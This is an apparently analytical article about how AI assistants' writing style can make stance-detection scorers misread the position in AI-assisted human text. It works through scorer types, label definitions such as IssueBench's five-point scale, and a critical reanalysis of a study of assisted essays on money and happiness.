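# Assistant writing style as a confound when scoring stance in AI-assisted human text

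## Stance scores and assistant writing style

Stance detection labels a text by the side it takes on a question, such as gun control or the closure of a street. In the usual version, described in *Capturing Stance Dynamics in Social Media* (Alkhalifa and Zubiaga, 2021), each post is labelled supporting, opposing or neutral, and researchers add up the labels to estimate what the public thinks. Since chat assistants became common writing aids, researchers have also used the method to study whether AI help changes the opinions that people express. They compare the scores of text that people wrote alone with the scores of AI-assisted text, which is text that goes out under a person's name after an AI model has drafted, rewritten or edited some or all of it. But assistants also change how a text is written, and that alone can change its score.

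Take an invented case. A resident writes to her local council:

> I think the council should close Mill Street to cars. It's loud, and my kids can't walk to school on their own because drivers cut through there.

She asks an assistant to improve the letter, and sends this instead:

> Closing Mill Street to cars is the right decision for the council. Although the change may inconvenience some drivers, persistent noise and heavy through-traffic currently prevent children from walking to school independently. A closure would create a safer, quieter and more welcoming street.

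Both letters should surely be labeled "supporting", because the clause about drivers concedes a drawback without withdrawing any support. If a scorer labels the first letter "supporting" and the second "neutral", the difference comes from the rewrite, not from the resident's opinion of Mill Street.

### Attitude, position, style and score

Four terms have distinct meanings here. The resident's *attitude* is what she believes about the closure, whatever she writes in the letter. The *position* is the view expressed in the text about the *target*, which is the question or proposal at issue. It can be for, against, qualified or absent. *Style* covers wording, tone and arrangement. The *stance score* is the label or number that a *scorer* assigns to the text for its position, and a scorer can be anything from a word list to a human reader.

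When somebody signs a draft that she only half agrees with, the position in the text differs from her actual attitude. If the scorer reacts to the draft's style, the stance score will also differ from the position in the text.

Computational researchers and linguists use the word "stance" differently. Alkhalifa and Zubiaga report that the prevailing definition in computational work makes stance depend on personal belief, evaluation or attitude, although a classifier receives only the text. In linguistics, Jiang and Hyland (2026), in *Taking a stance*, compare the "stance" of student essays with that of ChatGPT essays by counting markers of certainty, feeling and authorial presence. Their finding that ChatGPT takes a "far more invisible stance" is therefore about style. An essay can argue for banning fox hunting throughout and still contain hardly any of these markers.

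A little notation shows where the trouble sits. Write the score as a function *f* of position *p* and style *s*, with subscript 0 for unassisted text and 1 for assisted text. The measured shift then splits in two:

f(p₁, s₁) − f(p₀, s₀) = [f(p₁, s₁) − f(p₀, s₁)] + [f(p₀, s₁) − f(p₀, s₀)]

The first bracket is the effect of a changed position, with assistant style held fixed. The second is the effect of assistant style on an unchanged position. An ordinary experiment measures only the left-hand side. For Mill Street, the first bracket is zero because p₁ equals p₀, so any shift in the score comes from the second. To separate the brackets in general, a researcher needs (p₀, s₁) texts, which express the old position in the new style. Comparing assisted with unassisted writing does not supply them.

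### How scorers turn a text into a label

The simplest scorer is a program that counts words from a list of those that signal approval, disapproval, certainty or doubt. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) gives a small list for measuring certainty in models' explanations of moral judgements. Its hedges, words that weaken commitment to a claim, include "might", "may", "perhaps", "probably" and any form of "seem". Its boosters, words that strengthen commitment, include "clearly" and "definitely". The program matches whole words and ignores a match if "not", "never" or a similar word is among the three words before it. It finds no hedges in the first Mill Street letter, one in the second ("may"), and no boosters in either.

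The result depends on the word list. Jiang and Hyland count "think" as a booster and "would" as a hedge, so on their list the resident's own letter has a booster that the assistant removed, and the rewrite has a second hedge. Common words are especially hard to classify. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) warns that its booster list may be unreliable because words like "so", "right" and "well" have many uses besides emphasis. Jiang and Hyland dealt with this by checking every match by hand, which is hard to do for a million posts.

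A trained classifier is a model fitted to texts that people have already labelled. It labels new texts by whatever features went with each label in training. It can detect far more than a list can, including some positions that the writer only implies, but it can also rely on features that went with a label by chance. If the people in the training data who took a side mostly wrote "I think" and "can't", while the neutral texts read like official notices, then formality becomes evidence of neutrality. Alkhalifa and Zubiaga warn that a classifier trained on old posts may do worse on new ones because language and opinion both change. Rewriting by assistants is plausibly a fast change of the same kind.

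An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts with similar content get similar lists. A researcher can collect reference texts for and against a proposal, embed them, embed the new text, and see which references are nearer. The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists taken as vectors, which equals 1 when they point the same way. This procedure can't separate similarity of opinion from similarity of register, so a formal rewrite can move closer to whichever set of references is more formal.

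A judge model is a language model that a researcher prompts to label or rate texts. For labeling stance, the prompt names the target, lists the permitted labels and perhaps defines them, and the model returns one. Judge models follow implied meaning much better than a word count can, but wording also affects their ratings. In *Style over Substance* (2026), an experiment on AI peer review, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash rated rewrites of 504 papers. Adding hedges to a confidently worded version lowered the scores from all three models, while removing boosters made a significant difference only for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A judge's score can therefore fall when the only intended change is to a text's hedges. Because the models rated the merit of papers, the experiment does not show how often a judge would misread which side a letter is on.

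Human readers are the usual standard for the rest, and a classifier reproduces the reading habits of the people who labelled its training data. A careful reader would get both Mill Street letters right, but readers also take wording into account, especially when judging how strongly or confidently a writer holds a view.

### What assistants change in a text

How much style is there to react to? The most systematic evidence on recent models comes from van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*. He took 300 personal narratives, averaging 244 words, from oral histories, written recollections and online posts. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story under three instructions: improve it while preserving its meaning, improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone, or just rewrite it. That made 2,700 rewrites, and he compared each with its own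 original on 13 markers of style. On average all three models moved all 13 markers in the same direction. Some of the changes under the plain "improve" instruction, averaged over the models, were these:

| Marker | Change | Effect size (d) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-person pronouns | −8.6% | −0.57 |
| Contractions | −31.4% | −0.48 |
| Average word length | +8.5% | +1.50 |
| Commas | +66.6% | +1.40 |
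| Lexical diversity (MTLD) | +52.7% | +1.59 |
| Emotion words | +14.4% | +0.58 |

The effect size is Cohen's d, the average change divided by a standard deviation. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. (Van Nuenen used a different standard deviation for pronouns, contractions and emotion words than for the rest, so the column ranks the markers only roughly.)

He also found a change in how the stories explain things, which the table leaves out. Causal connectives such as "because" and "therefore" became rarer (d = −0.47), while abstract nouns such as "situation" and "realization" became more common (d = +0.58). The Mill Street rewrite similarly replaces "because drivers cut through there" with "heavy through-traffic". This could matter more than the commas for a scorer that looks for reasons given for a side.

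Instructing the assistant to preserve the author's voice reduced the average effect size by 32%, from 1.11 to 0.76, but this is still close to large. The instruction worked best on features the models add, such as emotion words, and worst on those they remove. It reduced the loss of first-person pronouns by only 10 to 15%. The average effect also differed greatly between models, at 0.60 for GPT-5.4 and 1.45 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two experiments with the same design but different assistants can therefore have style confounds of quite different sizes.

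Personal narratives are not well suited to studying stance, because most of them have no target and so no position to preserve. Van Nuenen did check that the rewrites kept the original meaning. The embeddings of rewrites and originals had average similarities of 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.22 for random pairs. But embedding similarity is a weak test of whether a rewrite preserves position, because changing one word can reverse a text's position while leaving its embedding close to the original's.

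The loss of the first person looks much larger in argumentative writing. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) found 50% fewer pronouns in essays that participants wrote with language models than in essays by participants who wrote alone. When three models revised existing student essays, pronouns fell by 40 to 60% and adjectives rose by 57 to 90%. Pronouns still fell by 31 to 56% when the models were asked for minimal edits, whereas people who revised the essays themselves typically changed any part of speech by less than 5%. A story about one's own life is hard to tell without "I", which probably explains much of the gap between these figures and van Nuenen's 8.6%. An argument is easier to write without it, even though many writers use "I think" to state their position.

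Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, asked six open models to improve student essays and very short argumentative texts in English and German, and measured the results with 57 metrics. Two of the models produced barely legible text and were excluded. The most detailed analysis covers Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2024, so these findings describe an older model than van Nuenen's do. On average, the models shortened the longer corpora by 5 to 37%, lengthened the very short texts by about 40%, and used longer words. Llama 3.1 mostly merged sentences, three to eight times per essay, and seldom added or deleted one. A classifier that sorts sentences into claims, premises and other parts found between 2.5 and 9 fewer premises per essay after the rewrite. Huber and Niklaus suspect that the premises were folded into merged sentences, which would leave the reasons in the text but make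 them harder for a sentence-by-sentence scorer to find.

They also looked for the positive slant that earlier studies had reported in model-written text, but in English average sentiment fell slightly, from 0.13 to 0.11 on a scale from −1 to +1. About 46% of Llama 3.1's rewrites became clearly less positive, and about 27% became clearly more positive. (The reported counts and percentages for these groups differ by a point or two.) The short German texts did become much more positive. Van Nuenen's rise in emotion words is compatible with the English result, since a text can gain both positive and negative words and keep the same balance. Formality is a fairly safe generalization about assistant style, but positivity is not, at least for arguments that a person has already written.

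Huber and Niklaus conclude that the meaning of the texts did not change, but their evidence is thin. It consists of a manual reading of ten texts per dataset and metrics for qualities such as tone and coherence. None of the metrics they describe measures which side an essay takes, so CLEAR establishes a good deal about *s* but very little about *p*.

### Hedging is not a constant

The corpus evidence does not support any general rule about hedging, although many people would name it first as a mark of assistant writing. It also seems the most likely way that style could turn "supporting" into "neutral".

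The linguists Jiang and Hyland compared 145 argumentative essays by British students with 145 that GPT-4, a 2023 model, wrote on the same topics, including boxing, fox hunting and Britain's relationship to the EU. The students used 21.25 hedges and 9.88 boosters per 1,000 words, while GPT-4 used 7.46 and 3.05. The students mentioned themselves 250 times and GPT-4 did so six times. Their earlier paper, *Rhetorical distinctions* (2025), reports a similar pattern, but it adds little independent support because it also compares ChatGPT with British students under the same framework.

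There are reasons not to rely on the threefold gap in hedges. One word, "would", makes up 36% of the students' hedges and 3% of GPT-4's. Without it, the rates are about 13.6 and 7.2 per 1,000 words, and the ratio falls from nearly three to under two. The prompt also told GPT-4 to write persuasively, which may have discouraged hedging. Finally, GPT-4 wrote these essays from scratch, while an assistant revising a person's draft starts with the hedges that person has already written.

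Revision does seem to affect style differently. In *AI and Metadiscourse*, Sanosi (2026) had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, revise 240 texts by learners of English. Words expressing the writer's feelings about a claim became more frequent, and linking words became less frequent. No other category, including hedges, changed significantly. A modest change could go undetected in 85,000 words, but it would be much smaller than the gap in the essays.

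Evidence on whether assistants make scientific prose more or less hedged is mixed. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging words in machine-learning abstracts fell 22.8% after language models arrived, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while assertive verbs held steady. This field-wide trend cannot show which abstracts were written or edited with an assistant. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT versions from GPT-5.5 on add clearly more unsupported qualifications when asked to make a paper hold up under review, and none when asked only to polish it.

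To judge whether hedges explain a neutral stance score, a researcher has to count the hedges in the texts being scored. A result about GPT-4 essays from 2023 doesn't show how much a 2026 model hedges when it edits someone's letter.

### How a scorer can invent a shift

Every scorer makes mistakes, but they distort a comparison only when their rate differs between the groups being compared, which is called differential error. An example with invented numbers shows how large the distortion can get.

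Suppose an experiment collects 1,000 unassisted and 1,000 assisted texts, and that in each group 200 are truly neutral and 800 take a side. The scorer correctly labels 90% of the neutral texts in each group, or 180. It also wrongly labels as neutral 5% of the opinionated unassisted texts and 20% of the opinionated assisted ones, because formal wording and occasional concessions make the assisted texts seem neutral.

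| | Unassisted | Assisted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral texts labelled neutral | 180 | 180 |
| Opinionated texts labelled neutral | 40 | 160 |
| Measured neutrality | 22% | 34% |
| True neutrality | 20% | 20% |

In the experiment, AI help raised measured neutrality from 22% to 34%, a relative rise of 55%, although nobody changed position. A larger sample would shrink the margin of error but would not remove the false 12-point increase.

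Let π be the true share of neutral texts, *c* the share of neutral texts that the scorer labels correctly, and *e* the share of opinionated texts that it wrongly labels neutral. Measured neutrality is then πc + (1 − π)e. If π and *c* are equal in both groups, the gap between the groups is (1 − π) times the difference in *e*, here 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12. A given difference in *e* therefore produces a larger gap when a larger share of the texts is opinionated.

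When error rates are equal in both groups, a scorer cannot produce a difference where none exists. If *e* were 5% in both groups and true neutrality rose from 20% to 30%, the scorer would report a rise from 22% to 30.5%, which slightly understates the change but gets its direction right.

This scorer correctly sorts neutral from opinionated texts 94% of the time when the texts are unassisted, but 82% of the time when they are assisted. A researcher who validated it only on ordinary human writing would report the 94% figure in good faith and miss the drop in accuracy on assisted texts.

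A researcher who knows the error rates can correct the measured share by rearranging the formula to π = (measured share − e) / (c − e). For the assisted texts, this gives (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 20%, which is the true share. A researcher who had only the error rates from unassisted writing would compute (0.34 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 34%, so the correction would appear to confirm the false result. The correction works only with error rates measured on assisted texts whose positions the researcher already knows.

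## How label definitions treat hedged and balanced text

Researchers don't agree on which texts are neutral, yet all of these error rates depend on such agreement. Studies define the *neutral label*, the middle category of a stance scale, in quite different ways. A letter that supports a proposal but concedes a point to its opponents can correctly count as "neutral" in one study and "for" in another.

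### The IssueBench scale

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026), in *IssueBench*, use an unusually detailed definition. IssueBench is a collection of 2.49 million prompts that ask a language model to write something, such as a blog post or an essay, about one of 212 political issues. To find out which side the resulting texts took, the researchers had a judge model place each one on a five-point scale:

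| Label | What the text contains |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Only the case for, with no mention of opposing views |
| 2 | About 90% for, plus a small mention of the other side or a qualifying statement |
| 3 | Neutral description, or a rough balance of pros and cons |
| 4 | About 90% against, with a similar small mention or qualification |
| 5 | Only the case against |

A sixth label covers refusals to write the text.

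Whether a text gets a 1 or a 2 depends mostly on how much space it gives the other side, and little on strength of feeling. "Closing Mill Street would be nice" gets a 1, while a furious demand for the closure that spends one clause on the inconvenience to drivers gets a 2. For the same reason, the resident's own draft of the Mill Street letter gets a 1 and the assistant's version gets a 2. Both labels are correct, but they differ by a full point even though the resident is still on the same side.

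The label definitions affect how to read one of the main results from Röttger and colleagues. When they told GPT-4o-mini to write in favour of an issue, most of its texts got a 1 on 90 of the 212 issues and a 2 on another 77. They call the second pattern "hedging" and treat it as a subtle distortion of stance, because the user had not asked for opposing views. That is a fair complaint about coverage, but the model did write on the side it was given, and neutral texts were in the majority on only six issues.

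The definitions also leave a gap between 2 and 3. A text that is 65% favourable falls well short of the 90% required for a 2, but it has a clear tendency, which the prompt explicitly rules out for a 3.

### Which labels the judge confused

Two of the researchers labelled 500 model responses by hand to test possible judges. They disagreed on 14, and a third researcher settled those. This is very high agreement for stance, but the team had written the guidelines, so outsiders might agree less.

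Röttger and colleagues then tried 13 language models with eight prompts each and compared them by macro F1. The F1 of a label combines its precision P, the share of texts with that label that deserve it, and its recall R, the share of deserving texts that get it, as 2PR/(P + R). Macro F1 is the plain average over all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The best combination, Llama 3.1 70B with the definitions above, scored 0.77. The same model scored 0.62 with the worst of the eight prompts, so the wording of the instructions mattered more than the choice among the better models. (Gemini 2.5 Flash later reached 0.82 on the same texts.)

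Leaving out the 60 refusals, the chosen judge's labels compare with the human ones as follows:

| Human label | Judge: 1 | Judge: 2 | Judge: 3 | Judge: 4 | Judge: 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 104 | 32 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 49 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 17 | 54 | 21 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 42 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 80 |

Only three of the 111 errors put a text on the wrong side. In 58, the judge confused "only" with "mostly", and merging those labels raises macro F1 to 0.88. The other 50 involve the neutral label, mostly because the judge assigned a side to texts that humans had called neutral. It agreed with the humans on 54 of those 93 texts. This judge therefore tends to understate neutrality, unlike the invented scorer in the previous section.

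Concessions still affect the judge's scores. Among texts that took a side, the judge gave a 3 (neutral) to 10 of the 119 that mentioned the other side or qualified their claims, but to only 1 of the 228 that did neither. A second sample of 900 responses, which the lead author labelled, shows the same pattern, with 31 of 337 against 3 of 375. Across both samples, the rates were 9.0% and 0.7%, so the judge was more than ten times as likely to call an opinionated text neutral if it contained a concession or qualification. If assistants add concessions, this is the kind of differential error that creates a false shift.

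The judge recognized 58% of neutral texts in one sample and 77% in the other. Both samples consist entirely of model-written responses to the same collection of prompts, so using either rate to correct scores for people's edited letters carries considerable risk. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) relies on the original validation for its use of the same judge and a similar prompt, which is less risky because it applies them to model-written text.

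### Neutral as doubt, and neutral as silence

The Swiss government sends voters a booklet explaining each upcoming referendum. In *Voting Booklet Bias*, Egli, Mamié and colleagues (2023) examined whether the September 2022 booklet was balanced. They trained a classifier on Swiss election candidates' comments, each labelled "for" or "against", and used it to estimate the probability *p* that each statement in the booklet was "for".

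Since the classifier had no neutral category, Egli and colleagues constructed one. They called a statement neutral if

|p − ½| ≤ σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of *p* over all statements on the same issue. Neutral here means that a two-way classifier is unsure, and the other statements determine how unsure it has to be. A statement with *p* = 0.8 is "for" when σ is 0.2 and neutral when σ is 0.4.

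The neutral band can become very wide. For two pension reforms in the booklet, most statements came out neutral even though the median *p* was above 0.9. The band must therefore have extended beyond 0.9, so the rule labelled some statements neutral even though the classifier gave them a better than 90% chance of being "for". Egli and colleagues concede that "neither" might be a more accurate name for the category, because a lack of evidence for either side may only mean that the method has detected no stance.

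The rule would be risky to use in an experiment on writing assistance. If a researcher computed σ separately for assisted and unassisted letters, and the assistant made the letters more alike, the assisted group's σ would shrink and its neutral band would narrow. Some letters could then lose their neutral label even though their own *p* had not changed.

A judge model can use an explicit definition instead, but that definition may be very short. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) mainly scored social media posts by their similarity to human examples. In a separate test of Grok, the assistant on X, they collected 1,170 single-sentence claims from its explanations of posts about abortion. Their similarity scorer performed poorly on the many neutral claims, so they had GPT-5.4 label the claims "for", "against" or "neutral", and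 defined neutral as no stance taken.

The prompt defines its labels mainly through 15 examples, five for each label. One of the neutral examples reports "significant debate" about when a fetus can feel pain. A bare comparison of death rates, lower for abortion than for childbirth, is an example of "for". A fact that helps one side therefore counts as a stance, while a report that people disagree does not. This is a reasonable way to treat Grok's claims, because an audit should catch one-sided choices of facts. It can give a very different result from the Swiss method, though. On a proposed ban on factory farming, the Swiss classifier labelled as neutral a statement that Switzerland already has some of the world's strictest animal-protection laws. By the logic of the GPT-5.4 examples, that statement would probably count as "against".

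Scores also depend on whether the scorer labels sentences or whole texts. If an assistant opens a letter with a neutral sentence, such as "There is significant debate about Mill Street", the share of sentences labeled "for" goes down, but the addition is no reason to label the whole letter differently.

Other prompts define "neutral" differently. In *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (2026), it covers texts with no discernible stance, texts unrelated to the target, texts that merely report information, and texts too ambiguous to classify. GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 confused "favor" with "against" far less often than the specialized decision model Jev did, but their advantage was much smaller on errors involving "neutral". A better model may not help much when the category is this mixed. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) splits the category in two, using "neutral" for a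 text that deliberately balances several perspectives and "no_stance" for one that evaluates nothing. I expect this distinction to matter a good deal for assistant writing, because without it a balanced essay would get the same label as a timetable.

### One paragraph, several labels

Here is an invented paragraph that gives the objections a fair hearing and then reaches a firm conclusion:

> Closing Mill Street would push traffic onto Park Road, and the people who live there are right to object. The bakery and the chemist would lose customers who come by car. These are real drawbacks, but the council should still close the street because children's safety on the way to school matters more.

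Nobody who reads to the end could doubt which side the writer is on. But about two thirds of the words concern the costs of the closure, and that is enough to separate the definitions:

| Definition | Likely label |
| --- | --- |
| IssueBench | 2 or 3; neither fits |
| Voting booklet, if *p* = 0.7 | "For" if σ is below 0.2, otherwise neutral |
| GPT-5.4 prompt adapted to the street, whole paragraph | "For" |
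| GPT-5.4 prompt adapted to the street, one sentence at a time | Two "against", one neutral, one "for" |
| *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* | Positive |

On the IssueBench scale, the paragraph falls between 2 and 3. A judge will choose 2 if it goes by the conclusion and 3 if it goes by the proportion of the text. Labeling sentence by sentence gives the oddest result, because the most common label is the opposite of what the writer wants. The prompt wasn't made for sentences cut out of an argument, and Tsirtsis and colleagues applied theirs to separate claims.

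### Is hedging itself a stance?

A linguist could reject the idea of a style confound by arguing that hedging is part of taking a stance, so a stance scorer should respond to it.

There is a reasonable basis for treating hedges and concessions as part of stance. Choi, Tan and colleagues (2012), in *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates*, quote the linguist Ken Hyland's definition of hedging as "the writer withholding full commitment to statements". Egli and colleagues cite another linguist, John Du Bois, for a definition of stance that includes attitude, evaluation and alignment. Concessions also fit this broad definition, because a writer who tells the people of Park Road that they are right to object aligns with them slightly.

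Suppose an assistant changes "close Mill Street" to "consider closing Mill Street" in a resident's letter to the council, and she signs the result. She has now asked the council for less, so I think the edit changed the letter's position from an outright demand to a qualified one. A scorer that treated the two requests as identical would miss that change, and a researcher who attributed it to style would be wrong.

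It does not follow that one scale should record everything that linguists include in stance. A text has a direction (which side it takes), a strength of commitment (how firmly it takes it) and a degree of coverage (how much room it gives the other side). These can vary separately:

| Text | Direction | Commitment | Coverage of the other side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The council should close Mill Street. It's loud." | For | Strong | None |
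| The paragraph about Park Road | For | Strong | Extensive |
| "Perhaps the council might close Mill Street. It seems rather loud." | For | Weak | None |

Choi and colleagues also treat hedging and taking a side as different things when they ask whether articles for and against genetically modified crops differ in how much they hedge. Enough hedges will eventually stop a text from taking a side, and "There may conceivably be some case for looking at Mill Street" is barely "for" at all. But most letters to a council hedge far less than that.

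Researchers can also score commitment by itself. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) uses a judge model to rate hedging from 0 to 4 and to rate emphasis on agreement separately. A speaker who gives in completely gets no credit for hedging unless they also soften a claim of their own.

Commitment is still hard to measure. That rubric lists "I think" as a hedge, while Jiang and Hyland count "think" as a booster. Two annotators working with Choi and colleagues marked sentences as certain or uncertain, and their agreement was 0.67 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One of them thought "more than threefold" made a sentence uncertain.

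The choice of scorer can reverse a result. *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026) measures negativity and certainty separately in the statements of public commentators, including the economist Kenneth Rogoff. Keyword counts linked pessimism with emphatic certainty for every speaker. When a language model labelled the same kind of material, no speaker showed a significant link of that sort, and Rogoff's negativity went with hedging instead (r = 0.875). Separate scales therefore do not guarantee accurate scores, but they make disagreements like this one visible.

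In a style confound, a researcher measures commitment or coverage but reports it as direction. Suppose 100 letters all support the closure, and 20 of them mention a drawback when written without an assistant, compared with 70 when written with one. The correct average on the IssueBench scale rises from 1.2 to 1.7. A careless reader could describe this as weaker support, even though all the letters are in favour both times.

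A judge with the error rates from the two IssueBench samples would also label as neutral about 2.3% of the unassisted letters and 6.5% of the assisted ones. That is a false rise of roughly four points, compared with 12 points in the earlier example.

On a five-point scale, a researcher can merge 1 with 2 and 4 with 5 to see how much of a shift remains. Three labels don't allow this check, because a scorer that responds to a concession or a hedge can only change the label to neutral or to the opposite side.

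## Essays on money and happiness that a judge model scored as neutral

Abdulhai and colleagues used a three-label scale of this kind in the user study for *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. They had 100 people write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" Heavy users of an AI assistant produced neutral essays 68.9% more often than people who wrote alone. Abdulhai and colleagues take this to imply that the AI-written essays "fail to convey users' actual opinions about the topic". But they didn't ask participants for those opinions before the writing began, so the claim depends on a judge model's scores of the finished essays.

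### Who wrote what

The participants were native English speakers living in the United States, who earned $8 each for a session of about 35 minutes. Of these, 45 were randomly assigned to a control group that wrote without AI or the internet. The other 55 could use GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, however they liked through a chat window.

After the sessions, Abdulhai and colleagues divided the 55 participants with access to the model by how much of their essay it had written. Participants counted as light users if they said the model had generated less than 40% of their text and the chat log confirmed this. There were 28 light users, including 12 who had refused to have the model generate any of their essay, and 27 heavy users.

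GPT-4o, a larger model from the same family, then labelled each essay as for, against or neutral. The 68.9% is a relative increase, so a rise from 10% to 17% would fit it as well as one from 40% to 68%. The reported significance test narrows this down. Suppose the test gave every neutral essay a 1 and every other essay a 0. Its result, t = −2.439 with 69 degrees of freedom, then implies that about 42% of the control essays and 71% of the heavy users' essays were neutral, or roughly 19 essays in each group. (The degrees of freedom also imply 71 essays, although 45 and 27 make 72.)

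The estimate above puts the gap between two small groups of people at 29 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 53 points. In their introduction, Abdulhai and colleagues call this result "a 70% change in the argumentative stance of essays", which sounds as if most essays had switched stance.

They also report two p-values for the gap, 0.017 with the chart of the results and "p < 0.036" in the main text, without explaining the difference. (A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if only chance were at work.) The first matches the t-test. The second may come from a different test of the same counts, since a chi-squared test with the usual small-sample correction gives about 0.04 for 19 of 45 against 19 of 27. Both are below the conventional threshold of 0.05, so the gap is probably not just noise, but a p-value can't show what caused it.

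### Could the judge have misread the essays?

GPT-4o may have scored balanced, impersonal prose as neutral even when the essay took a side, which would be a case of differential error. Abdulhai and colleagues mention no comparison of the judge's scores with human labels, so its error rate is unknown for both groups. They describe its task as finding the extent to which an essay "agreed or disagreed with the question". Agreement presumably means answering yes, but it is unclear how qualified a yes could be and still count as agreement.

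The heavy users' essays differed in style from the control essays. They used far fewer pronouns and relied more on statistics (t = 4.82) and expert opinion (t = 2.78). An essay that reports research findings about income can easily sound neutral to a judge model even when all the findings support the same conclusion.

There is some indirect evidence that judge models respond to writing style. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), a study of how language models handle contested questions, found that models acting as judges prioritized presentation and the quality of reasoning. It also found that models don't naturally take a neutral stance unless the prompt offers one, and GPT-4o had a neutral label available. But the study examined the models' own verdicts, which is a different task from labelling someone else's essay.

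To produce the whole gap, the judge would have to misread about half of the heavy users' opinionated essays as neutral. This assumes that 42% of the essays in both groups were truly neutral and that the judge made no mistakes on the control essays. About 11 of the 27 heavy users' essays would then be neutral and 16 would take a side, so the judge would have to misread 8 of those 16 to count 19 as neutral. The IssueBench judge misread only 9% of the opinionated texts that contained a concession or qualification. An error rate of one half is hard to believe for a model like GPT-4o, unless the essays were much harder to classify than the IssueBench texts. But if the true gap is 5 points, the bottom of the confidence interval, an error rate of about 9% would be enough to produce it.

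### Essays that answer "up to a point"

The essays may well have been harder to classify because the obvious answer to the question is qualified. Most people would probably agree that money helps a lot if you can't pay the rent, and less once you can. If the estimate is right, the judge model scored 42% of essays as neutral even in the control group, where AI could not have been the reason.

Abdulhai and colleagues include sample essays from each group, with chat logs for the participants who had the assistant. One heavy user first asked for ideas, then for an introduction arguing that people need some money for the basics but that money alone can't bring true happiness. GPT-4o-mini wrote the introduction with that thesis. The user then asked for a paragraph on research showing that extreme wealth adds little happiness, and assembled the replies into an essay. The appendix presents the essay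 as "A neutral balanced take".

That essay takes a position its writer chose, and in one place the final text states it even more firmly than the model's draft. GPT-4o-mini had written that relationships and purpose "play a crucial role" in lasting happiness, while the finished essay calls them "far more important" than a comfortable income. The user presumably made that change.

Compare its main claim with those of two other samples:

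| Writer | Main claim | How the appendix presents the essay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unassisted | Money doesn't lead to happiness, but it can make life easier | "Happiness is friendship and loved ones, not money" |
| Light user | Money can certainly lead to happiness, but it isn't the main factor | Arguments for why money leads to happiness |
| Heavy user | Money meets basic needs, but it can't bring true happiness by itself | "A neutral balanced take" |

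The unassisted writer and the heavy user hold almost the same view, but the unassisted writer asks whether money leads to happiness and answers "I do not think so", while the heavy user's essay never answers as bluntly. These descriptions come from the appendix and may not match GPT-4o's labels. If GPT-4o drew the same distinction, its neutral label depended partly on whether the writer gave a plain first-person answer, which an assistant tends to remove.

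Qualified views cannot explain the gap by themselves. A random draw determined who got the assistant, so people with qualified views should have been about equally common among the 45 and the 55. Such views could still contribute if, for example, the judge labels a qualified view "against" when a person states it and "neutral" when an assistant does, or if people with qualified views are more inclined to let the assistant write.

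Some of the essays do avoid taking a side. The other printed essay by a heavy user came from a conversation in which the user never expressed an opinion about money. The user asked whether the topic was subjective or objective, gave the model the essay question, and then requested an objective opening, a transition to a subjective viewpoint and a passage doing justice to both. When the user then wrote "Now reach a conclusion", the model concluded that the relationship between money and happiness is "multifaceted". A careful human reader might also call this essay neutral, although it does say that money matters less beyond a certain income.

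In that case both the lack of a position and the style came from the assistant, which is the effect Abdulhai and colleagues have in mind. In a parallel study of news writing, Kaeberlein and Alikhani (2025) had people compare original articles with AI-edited and AI-generated ones, and found that the models often tended towards neutrality. So human readers can notice the tendency too, although these readers were judging media bias and their perceptions differed from automatic evaluations.

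In a light user's chat log, by contrast, most of the essay's neutrality was there before GPT-4o-mini replied. The appendix also describes this essay as neutral, but the draft that the user pasted into the chat already contained both sides of the argument. It included the point that a walk or a joke with family costs nothing, and then the question of whether somebody worried about bills could enjoy either. GPT-4o-mini suggested clearer wording and a more polished ending.

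Whether the heavy users' essays misstated their views is a separate question. Heavy users rated their essays as much less in their own voice than the control group did (t = 5.799) and somewhat less creative, but were about equally satisfied with them. An essay can express a person's opinion in someone else's voice, so the voice rating doesn't establish that opinions were lost. A question at the end of the session addressed this more directly, inviting participants to comment on how well the essay reflected their "own views and writing style", as well as on their effort and what they had learned. Those comments could distinguish participants who asked for a qualified thesis from those who accepted one the model offered, but the claim that opinions were lost rests on the judge model's labels instead.

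### Who chose to rely on the assistant

Access to GPT-4o-mini was assigned at random, but participants chose how much to use it. People with firm views on money might have found it easier to write the essay than to explain those views to a chatbot, while those with no particular view, or no interest in the question, had a good reason to let the model write it. The 27 heavy users may therefore have included many people whose essays would have been neutral anyway.

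The researchers acknowledge on the project page for *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that they conditioned their results on this choice, and say they sorted people into light and heavy users before running the analyses. Sorting people beforehand stops anyone from adjusting the groups to suit the results, but it doesn't make them comparable.

There are reasons to think that heavy and light users of AI already differed before they wrote their essays. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a survey in which young people who struggled with writing were more likely to adopt AI text wholesale. They also gave their own participants a questionnaire beforehand about their confidence as writers, their trust in AI and how often they used it. Comparing heavy and light users' answers could reveal some of the selection, but the questionnaire didn't cover opinions about money, which matter most here.

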